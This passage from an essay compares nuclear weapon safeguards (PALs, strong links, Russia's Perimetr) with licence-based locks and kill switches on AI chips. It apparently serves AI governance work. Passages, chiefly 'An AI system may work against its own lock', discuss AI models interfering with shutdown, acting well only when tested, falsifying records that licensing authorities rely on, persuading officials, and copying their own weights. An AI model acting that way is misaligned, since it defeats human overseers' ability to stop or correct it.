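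Sandia's engineers then named four weapons that needed urgent attention: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike Hercules missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, and changes followed, but Brodie still listed the same four as a concern in 1987. The last of the older weapons that failed the 1968 standard did not come off alert until 1990.

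Even a weapon with the new features could lose one of them. The B61-5 bomb had two strong links, but the Air Force wanted to carry it on old F-4 aircraft in Europe that had no equipment for sending the unique signal in flight. Either the loading crew could send the signal on the ground, or someone could bypass the strong link with a switch on the bomb's case. Stevens argued that the crew should send the signal as late as possible, when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force chose the bypass, so its aircraft stood on alert with one of the two strong links bypassed. If the other link met its design figure, the chance of a detonation in an accident rose from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000.

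This dispute also shows why Sandia insisted on keeping safety devices separate from PALs. Stevens explains that a PAL should unlock as soon as a proper order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. A safety switch should keep its circuit open until as late as possible, after the weapon is on its way to a target. If one device did both jobs, the weapon would be either unready or less safe during the hours in between, while the loaded aircraft waits.

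### How a false Perimetr launch could happen

Perimetr has the same weakness on a larger scale, since it also depends on several conditions that one event could meet. Barrett's 2016 study for RAND, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, uses a fault tree to analyse how Perimetr could lead to a mistaken launch. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through everything that would have to go wrong. The study follows the accounts in which the system includes explosion sensors and a person in the bunker makes the final decision.

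Four things then have to happen. The Russian leadership activates Perimetr in a crisis (*A*), the sensors register what looks like a nuclear blast (*B*), the bunker loses contact with the leadership at about the same time (*C*), and the crew goes ahead with the launch (*L*). The chance of a false launch in a given year is

P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*) × P(*L* given *A*, *B* and *C*)

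The third factor is the chance that the lines are dead given that there has just been a blast, which may be much higher than the chance that they are dead on an ordinary day.

Barrett imagines terrorists who explode a nuclear bomb near Washington during a crisis and another near Moscow two minutes later. The Moscow bomb sets off the sensors and cuts the bunker's lines to headquarters and its ordinary radio and television reception. The officer in the bunker feels the explosion and sees on the console that all the conditions have been met, but cannot know that somebody has attacked Washington too.

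The next table compares this case with one in which a blast and a communications failure merely coincide. All the figures are illustrative.

| Factor | Blast and lost links are unrelated | One bomb causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders activate Perimetr during the year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Sensors register a false sign of American attack while it is active | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Lines to the leadership are dead at the same time | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 |
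| Crew launches | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| False launch in a year | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 400,000 |

The only difference is in the third row, and it makes a false launch a hundred times more likely. More telephone lines would not necessarily help. If five lines each independently had a 10% chance of being out of order, all five would be out only once in 100,000 times, but a bomb could destroy all five if they ran through the same building.

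The true gap may be larger than a hundredfold, because the other factors are also not independent. A crew that has felt the ground shake and can't pick up any radio station is probably more willing to launch than one with a blinking light and a working radio. A crisis also puts unusual loads on communications and attracts cyberattacks, so the lines are more likely to fail during the weeks when Perimetr is active. Barrett also worries about an attack by a third country such as China, which might strike communications and set off explosions at the same time. Ideally the crew would consider this possibility, but the console would not show which country was responsible.

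Asteroids can also cause false signals. Barrett cites a 1994 study which found that about eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least 1,000 tons of TNT (one kiloton), and about one a year with at least 20 kilotons, somewhat more than the Hiroshima bomb. In October 1990, American satellites detected such an explosion over the central Pacific and registered it as a possible nuclear event. The Defense Department took several months to determine the cause.

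Very few asteroid explosions would happen near Perimetr's sensors. The area within 100 kilometres of Moscow is about one part in 16,000 of the Earth's surface. If asteroids arrive evenly over the globe, a 20-kiloton explosion would occur above that area about once in 16,000 years, and one of at least a kiloton about once in 2,000 years. To trigger Perimetr, the explosion would also have to come while the system was active and the communication lines were down. An asteroid produces light and a pressure wave but no nuclear radiation, so sensors that required radiation would ignore it. A terrorist's nuclear bomb would pass every test because it is a real nuclear explosion, and the error would be about who was responsible.

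### How long should a chip's licence last?

An expiring licence stops a chip if no renewal arrives before it runs out, so designers protect against ordinary network faults mainly by making the licence last longer than most of them.

Consider a data centre whose connection to the licence authority fails 20 times a year, for two hours on average. Suppose the length of an outage follows an exponential distribution, a standard assumption under which short outages are common and long ones increasingly rare. The chips renew their licences every hour while the connection works, and each renewal resets the remaining time to its full length. If a renewal fails, they try again as soon as the connection returns. (Petrie's designs add each new allowance to what is left, so the authority would have to send just enough to top it up.)

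When an outage begins, the last renewal is at most an hour old. A 6-hour licence therefore has at least five hours left, and the chips stop only if the outage lasts longer than that. For a licence of *T* hours, the number of false stops a year is at most

20 × e<sup>−(*T* − 1)/2</sup>

where e is about 2.718 and the 2 is the average outage in hours.

| Licence length | False stops a year, at most | About one every | Longest time chips can run after permission is withheld |
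|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 12 | month | 2 hours |
| 6 hours | 1.6 | 7 months | 6 hours |
| 12 hours | 0.08 | 12 years | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | 0.0002 | 5,000 years | 24 hours |

Every extra 4.6 hours of licence length makes false stops ten times rarer. On these figures, a 24-hour licence looks like a very good choice because it almost eliminates false stops, though the authority may have to wait up to a day when it wants the chips to stop. If a day is too long, a 12-hour licence still causes a false stop only about once a decade.

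The last row of the table is not believable, however. An exponential distribution implies that a connection that has been down for a day is as likely to come back in the next two hours as one that failed a minute ago. But an outage that has already lasted a day probably has an unusual cause, such as an earthquake, a war or a serious cyberattack, and may last many more days.

Suppose that, on top of the ordinary faults, a disaster cuts off the authority for three days once in 50 years on average. This adds 0.02 false stops a year to every row. The 6-hour licence is barely affected, but the 24-hour licence now causes about a hundred times as many false stops as the table shows. Extending it to 30 or even 48 hours would prevent almost none of them. The licence would have to last more than three days to outlast the disaster, and an owner who had lost permission could then keep running the hardware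 for that long.

A disaster that took down the authority would also affect many data centres at once. When ordinary cable faults stop scattered sites, customers can move their work elsewhere. If the authority goes down, every licensed chip it serves stops within the same day, so a hospital or power company whose backup is at another licensed data centre would lose both its main service and its backup.

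Spreading the signing power among several governments helps less than it seems to, for the same reason. The figure of one missed renewal in 860 under a 3-of-5 rule assumes that the signers fail independently. If there is also a 1% chance that a single event cuts off three or more of them, the figure rises to about 1 in 90. Signers in different countries are much less independent than they appear if they rely on the same undersea cable, cloud company or brand of signing equipment.

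In an emergency, whatever prevents the authority from renewing licences may also be a reason to stop the chips. If an escaped AI system is attacking networks, the authority may be unable to send anything, and it would want the licences to expire. If a flood has destroyed the authority's office, letting them expire does only harm. The chips can't distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to decide beforehand, for each group of chips, whether it would be worse to stop them by mistake or to leave them running by mistake. A cluster that trains the most advanced models could reasonably get a much shorter licence than one that runs a hospital's software.

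### Switching on the trigger only in a crisis

Perimetr normally stays off in peacetime, which is probably its most important protection against a false launch. Barrett points out that if Russia left it on, there would be some chance of a mistaken launch even in a year without a crisis.

The Soviet Union applied the same idea to its forces as a whole. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, explains that Soviet planners expected an attack to come only in a crisis, which would give them time to raise readiness, disperse mobile missiles and move the leaders to bunkers. They had little choice, because in many scenarios Russian satellites and radars could not both confirm an American attack until 10 to 17 minutes before the first impact, compared with 20 to 25 minutes for the American system. Podvig concludes that in peacetime Russian forces could not rely on launching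 before the warheads arrived, so a false alarm was less likely to lead to a launch.

Keeping a trigger off except during crises reduces the risk of an accident by an amount that depends on when false signals occur. Suppose a crisis lasts about a week, or 2% of the year. If false signals are equally likely at any time, keeping the trigger off for the rest of the year makes an accident 50 times less likely. If they are ten times as likely during the crisis, an accident becomes only about six times less likely. That reduction is still well worth having, but all the remaining risk falls in the week when people are most likely to believe a false signal.

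Switching a system on can be dangerous too. Podvig warns that if two countries have openly taken their missiles off alert, a crisis could start a race to put them back on alert, and each would have a reason to strike before the other was ready. He suggests that countries keep their missiles off alert most of the time without revealing when, so that an attacker could never be sure of catching them unprepared.

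This lesson does not apply well to a chip held by an adversary. If a licence requirement stays off until a crisis, turning it on means sending the chip a message. That message is effectively a kill signal, and the chip's owner can block it by unplugging the network cable. The requirement can only work on smuggled chips if it is on from the day they leave the factory.

In a gentler version, for chips whose owners cooperate, the authority could issue 24-hour licences in normal times and switch to 6-hour ones when it becomes worried. An owner could not avoid the change by unplugging the cable, because the old licence would run out within a day. But shorter licences cause more false stops, and a crisis may well bring more outages. With 6-hour licences, the chance of a false stop over two weeks is about 6% in ordinary conditions, and would be almost 50% if outages became ten times as frequent.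 Owners who saw a crisis coming might also hurry to finish a training run or stockpile licences before the change, much as two armies might race to raise their alert levels.

### A fallback that lets people wait

One argument for Perimetr is that it gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. Barrett cites Blair for the view that a dependable Dead Hand could be less dangerous than a policy of launching on warning. But the system would have to be so dependable that its sensors could distinguish an American attack from a terrorist's bomb, another country's attack or an asteroid, and that nobody outside the leadership could activate it.

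Podvig agrees that leaders shouldn't have to act on warnings, but his solution is to remove early warning from the decision entirely. He opposes most proposals to improve Russia's warning system with new sensors or shared data, because each new part can interact with the old ones in ways that nobody foresees. For example, if the United States placed a sensor next to its missile silos to reassure Russia that nothing had been launched, and the sensor stopped transmitting during a crisis, Russian officers might suspect tampering.

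He also argues that a more reliable system can be more dangerous if people trust it too much. Suppose one system gives a convincing false alarm every 10 years, and its operators are so used to its faults that they would act on only 1 alarm in 1,000. A better system gives a false alarm every 100 years, but its operators would act on 1 in 10. On average, the first leads to a mistaken launch once in 10,000 years and the second once in 1,000. Podvig thinks the American system may have been like the second, because operators who regard it as highly reliable might not question its alarms.

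His objection also counts against relying on Perimetr, a complicated system that people might trust more than it deserves. It counts less against simple fallbacks such as a weak link, which has no software and makes no decisions. A weak link melts at a known temperature, so weapon designers could trust it in accidents they had never imagined.

An expiring licence can give officials time to investigate an unclear sign that an AI system is dangerous. They might otherwise order an immediate shutdown for fear of losing contact with the chips later, but the chips will stop when the licence expires even if the connection fails. Waiting a few hours only makes sense if the system can't do much damage in that time. An AI that may already be breaking into other companies' computers requires something as fast as OpenAI's Control Room.

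Lawful users need a fallback too. A hospital, for example, needs to be able to switch to ordinary computers that require no licence, so that the authority can refuse a doubtful renewal without putting patients at risk. Otherwise officials will be under pressure to renew whatever the warning signs, and the licence will do very little to restrain its holder.

In either case, the same fault must not be able to disable both the fallback and the system it backs up. A second shutdown order sent over the same network as the first is of little use when the fault is in the network. In OpenAI's September incident, the fallback that worked was a person stopping the run by hand.

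## Where the comparison between warheads and AI chips fails

### Locking a warhead costs almost nothing

A nuclear warhead spends nearly all its time in storage or on alert, and its owner hopes never to use it. Locking it is a problem only if a valid order arrives without the code. But an AI chip earns back its price by running day and night. If a chip's work is worth $2 an hour (an illustrative figure), a data centre with 100,000 chips loses $4.8 million for each day it is locked.

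A shutdown would do more than financial harm to some users. Nvidia lists DNA sequencers, city traffic-management systems, medical scanners and radar systems among the machines that contain its chips. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organizations to plan for one. A service that has to work 99.9% of the time can be down for less than nine hours a year, so a mistaken day-long shutdown would use up nearly three years' allowance.

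This weakens the simplest lesson of the PAL, which is to keep a dangerous device locked until someone with authority unlocks it. Strong negative control on a warhead might do harm only if the weapon is ordered into use, which may never happen, but on a chip that people depend on, it does harm whenever a permission fails to arrive.

Users can reduce that harm by preparing for it. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that some American hospital groups now design an AI tool's off switch before they launch the tool. A hospital can plan at the same time how its staff will work without the tool.

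Chips also allow milder measures than warheads do. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that broader measures, such as cutting power to a whole data centre rather than to one chip, cause more collateral damage. A PAL is either locked or unlocked, but a cloud company can stop one customer's job and leave a hospital's job running in the same building, provided it knows which job is dangerous.

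### A wrong stop can usually be undone

Stopping an AI chip is reversible, unlike launching a ballistic missile. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so an interrupted run loses only the work done since the last copy. The U.S. House bill on AI kill switches would require a company carrying out a shutdown order to preserve the model's *weights*, the internal numbers that training produces. The company could then restore the model if the order turned out to be a mistake.

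Officials therefore need much less evidence to stop a chip than to launch a missile. If a mistaken stop costs *C* and a correct one prevents harm worth *H*, stopping is worthwhile on average when the chance that the system is dangerous exceeds

*C* / (*C* + *H*)

If shutting down chips costs $5 million and could prevent $1 billion in harm, a shutdown is worthwhile once the probability of that harm exceeds about 0.5%. No sane government would launch missiles on a 0.5% chance that it was under attack. Perimetr's designers had good reason to require several signs of an attack, but a chip shutdown with equally strict conditions would often come too late.

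But acting on such weak evidence would mostly stop safe systems. If officials stopped 200 systems that each had a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, they would be wrong about 199 on average. Owners who kept losing $5 million to false alarms would look for ways around the switch, and officials might stop believing the alarms.

A temporary stop can also do permanent harm. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, an article on Representative Lieu's website, Lieu says AI is moving into tasks such as controlling transportation systems and defending computer networks. If a shutdown switched off a network's defences during an attack, restarting them the next day would not bring back stolen data. For systems like these, it makes sense to be almost as cautious as with nuclear weapons.

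### An AI system may work against its own lock

The designers of the PAL worried about thieves, allies and unstable officers, but they never had to worry that the bomb itself would resist control, because a warhead has no aims. An AI system can pursue a goal, and it can reach most goals more easily if it keeps running. Some AI models have already interfered with attempts to shut them down in laboratory tests, and Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

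The House bill allows for this possibility, and it also counts a system's unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss of control.

A circuit that checks a licence is fairly well protected against persuasion, because it accepts only a valid signature. The people who issue the signature are easier to influence. An AI system could behave well whenever it detected a test, falsify the records that the licensing authority relies on, or convince officials that stopping it would be a disaster.

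This weakens the lesson that requiring several people to agree makes a system safe, because the same deception could work on all of them. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the illustrative figures used earlier gave an enemy a 1 in 860 chance of being able to license forbidden chips, assuming each signer was captured independently. If there is also a 2% chance that one convincing false report misleads at least three governments, the enemy's chance rises to about 1 in 47. Adding signers would reduce it very little if they all read the same report.

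Nuclear organizations have long experience of controlling agents with aims of their own, namely their officers. The two-person rule treats every officer as a possible threat, however good his record. An AI developer could apply the same principle by never letting a model monitor itself or handle its own licence renewals. The principle is weaker when applied to AI, because two launch officers have roughly equal abilities and can each tell what the other is doing, whereas a human supervisor or a weaker AI monitor may not understand what a more capable system is doing.

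Officers can also refuse orders, which is sometimes good. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) that AI systems need a robust moral sense for this reason. His example is Stanislav Petrov, who treated a satellite warning as false. Patel acknowledges a difficulty, writing that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". A system that can refuse an unlawful order might also refuse a lawful order to stop.

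### A copied model can run on hardware with no lock

The owner of a stolen warhead will probably notice that it is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place, so their owner may notice nothing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. An internet connection that carries a billion bits a second could send it anywhere in a little over two hours, well before a 6-hour licence expired.

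Controlling a nuclear weapon means controlling what it can do. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) finds AI similar to nuclear technology in its possible consequences, but not in how it spreads. Fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody can recall or repair a model after its developer publishes the weights.

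It also describes a way to train new models without a large data centre. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (another name for weights) on machines on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links. These models are small by current standards, but an authority would have no central place to stop the training.

A copied model still needs hardware to run, and the most capable models need a lot of fast chips. In this respect, weights are more like the blueprints for a bomb than the bomb. Suppose one running copy takes 16 advanced chips, and 1% of a stock of a million chips have no lock. Those 10,000 chips could run 625 copies at once, compared with 62,500 if no chips had locks.

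Whether a hundredfold reduction is enough depends on the danger. An escaped system trying to break into other computers may need no more than 625 copies. A secret project trying to train a leading model would be much more constrained, since 10,000 chips is about the scale of project that Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent. Chip locks are therefore more promising as a limit on large training runs than as a way to stop a model that has already escaped.

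### Whom would a chip shutdown deter?

Although the Soviet Union kept Perimetr secret, an enemy government that knew about it could have reasoned about the consequences of a strike.

An expiring licence might discourage a company from buying smuggled chips, because the chips would soon stop working. Any good lock provides some deterrence of this kind. Strategists call it deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment, because it doesn't depend on a threat of retaliation.

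The threat of shutdown could conceivably be aimed at the AI system itself. It would influence the system only if the system knew about it and had aims that a shutdown would frustrate. Such a system might behave well, but it might also hide its intentions or act before the next renewal. Soviet leaders who feared a decapitation strike faced a similar pressure to fire early. Making shutdown more certain would therefore not necessarily make such a system safer.

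The closest parallel to nuclear deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes the idea: rival powers could each attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, and this shared vulnerability would deter either from trying to dominate the world with superintelligent AI. The threat would again be directed at governments that can reason about retaliation.

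But that threat comes from a rival's deliberate sabotage, and a timer inside a chip adds nothing to it. The threat also works only if each government can tell what the other is doing, and a government might well miss a secret training run, unlike a nuclear attack on a capital city.

Perimetr's fail-deadly logic is therefore of little use to designers of chip shutdowns. The argument that Perimetr allowed leaders to wait is more relevant, because it doesn't depend on an enemy knowing about the system.

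### Harmful computation can look like ordinary work

A PAL controls a distinct step, when a crew tries to arm a weapon. AI chips have no such step, because they do much the same multiplications whether they are helping a student with homework or helping a terrorist design a virus. A licence permits a chip to run for a time, but it doesn't show that any particular use is acceptable.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers using external signs, such as power consumption and network traffic, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. These results come from data centres whose operators weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against deliberate disguise. Most AI training is harmless, so detecting it doesn't show that anything dangerous is happening.

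Rare offences make the problem harder. Suppose data centres run 100,000 large jobs a year, of which ten are forbidden, and a detector catches 95% of the forbidden jobs but also flags 5% of the permitted ones. It would flag about 5,000 permitted jobs and nine or ten forbidden ones, so only about 1 in 500 flagged jobs would be forbidden.

Developers can also split a training run into smaller jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND calculation that developers could hide the training of BLOOM, an openly available language model, as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations each.

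A lock can work without detecting harm, however. With a PAL, the people who control the code judge whether a nuclear strike is justified. An AI authority could likewise require permission for something easy to define, such as starting a training run above a certain size. It would then miss dangerous work below that size. This gap is serious because fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

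In an AI emergency, officials would face a much harder decision than an officer who finds an intruder beside a warhead. They would have to identify the right target quickly. Feldgoise and colleagues write that officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers still haven't made clear who would decide, what would be shut off, or when a shutdown would be justified.

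### An arsenal has one owner, and AI chips have thousands

Kennedy could order locks for the weapons assigned to NATO because they all belonged to the United States, and fitting them still took 14 years. AI chips belong to companies, universities and governments around the world, so no president can order locks for all of them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published an argument that AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them, partly because tens of firms and countries are developing it.

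Even a single government may have trouble shutting down chips on its own territory. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. If the companies didn't act voluntarily, officials would probably have to go through the courts.

Cutting grid power might not shut down a data centre. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. An engineer who can get inside a known data centre may be able to turn it off relatively easily, but a government has the harder task of finding the system, establishing its authority and making the order effective.

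A national switch also cannot shut down systems abroad. The British government rejected calls for one in September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). The objection in Hale's headline is that a country with such a switch would still face superintelligent systems built in the United States.

The American government wanted PALs because they kept its weapons under its own control. The buyer of a licensed chip, however, would have to accept a lock that someone else controls. Patel argues that no military can let a private company hold a kill switch for technology its operations depend on, and many governments would object to a foreign licensing authority having one. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, works with the consent of its member states and can't switch off their reactors remotely.

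Advanced AI chips have far fewer makers than owners, which favours chip locks. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, acknowledge that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Governments could require a lock at the factory, before the chips reach thousands of owners. Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary, and they cite reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China as a sign that control is already imperfect.

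Countries could also share the design of a lock without sharing the keys. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws this kind of lesson from Cold War cooperation on PALs, when the United States made itself safer by helping its competitor, the Soviet Union, become safer. Each government would keep its own keys, which avoids much of the sovereignty problem. Such locks could stop thieves and disobedient employees, but not a government that had decided to build a dangerous system itself.

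RAND also warns that helping China make its AI safer could help it make its AI more capable, and suggests that talks about risk management or incident reporting may be better than technical cooperation. Hatz describes a related finding by Ding (2024), who studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to trust each other, because working together could expose sensitive information. Cooperating on a lock built into an advanced AI chip would be difficult for the same reason.

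### Does the nuclear comparison help or mislead?

The debate over comparing AI chips to nuclear weapons extends well beyond locks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, says it is stupid to compare his company's chips to atomic bombs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*. Neither is neutral, because both have a commercial interest in chip export rules.

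Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, prefers the nuclear comparison to the usual ones with electricity and the Industrial Revolution. Chakravorti sees similarities including systemic risks, a need for coordination, and inadequate institutions.

Patel disagrees, arguing that a nuclear bomb "does one thing" while AI is more like industrialization. Governments didn't respond to the Industrial Revolution by taking control of every factory, and Patel thinks they should ban specific destructive uses of AI rather than control the whole technology.

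Horowitz and Kahn make the most developed case against the comparison. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no ingredient that governments can control as tightly as plutonium or enriched uranium. In their view, the nuclear model gives people false hope that an international body could stop AI from spreading, and it distracts from more practical work. They would rather build on institutions such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that many countries use.

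*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race.

Most of these objections are to using nuclear history as a model for deciding who may have AI, and they have less force against specific engineering lessons. Someone could agree with everything Horowitz and Kahn write and still learn from the Goldsboro crash that several safeguards give little protection if one event can defeat them all.

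They also observe that a single old nuclear weapon has enormous strategic value, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This difference even favours chip locks, since it is another reason a lock can fail occasionally and still be useful.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, and defends the comparison. Hatz found that writers often use it in ways that don't require the two technologies to be very similar. They use it to supply concepts for analysing rivalry between states, warnings from past failures, and examples that make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

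The Baruch Plan was an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A system in which only the US government could sign licences for the world's AI chips would invite the same objection.

Other works in Hatz's review borrow from nuclear power regulation, including incident reporting and the rule that operators must show in advance that risks are below a set limit. These lessons are about how organizations manage danger and don't depend on AI being a weapon.

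Hatz counts discovering that a nuclear policy won't work for AI as a useful lesson. This is the weak point in Hatz's defence, because almost any comparison would be useful by that standard. A fairer test is whether nuclear history teaches something that a closer comparison would not.

Feldgoise and colleagues start from industrial safety, where emergency systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. For a cooperative owner deciding when to stop its own chips, a refinery is probably a better model than a missile silo. Refineries and data centres both run continuously, lose money when they stop, can usually start again, and belong to many different companies.

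But a refinery's emergency system doesn't normally have to withstand an owner who wants to disable it, or keep working after a thief has taken it to another country. Nuclear designers spent decades on problems much more like these, so their experience is more useful for chips in hostile hands. Neither field has much experience with equipment that might try to prevent its own shutdown.
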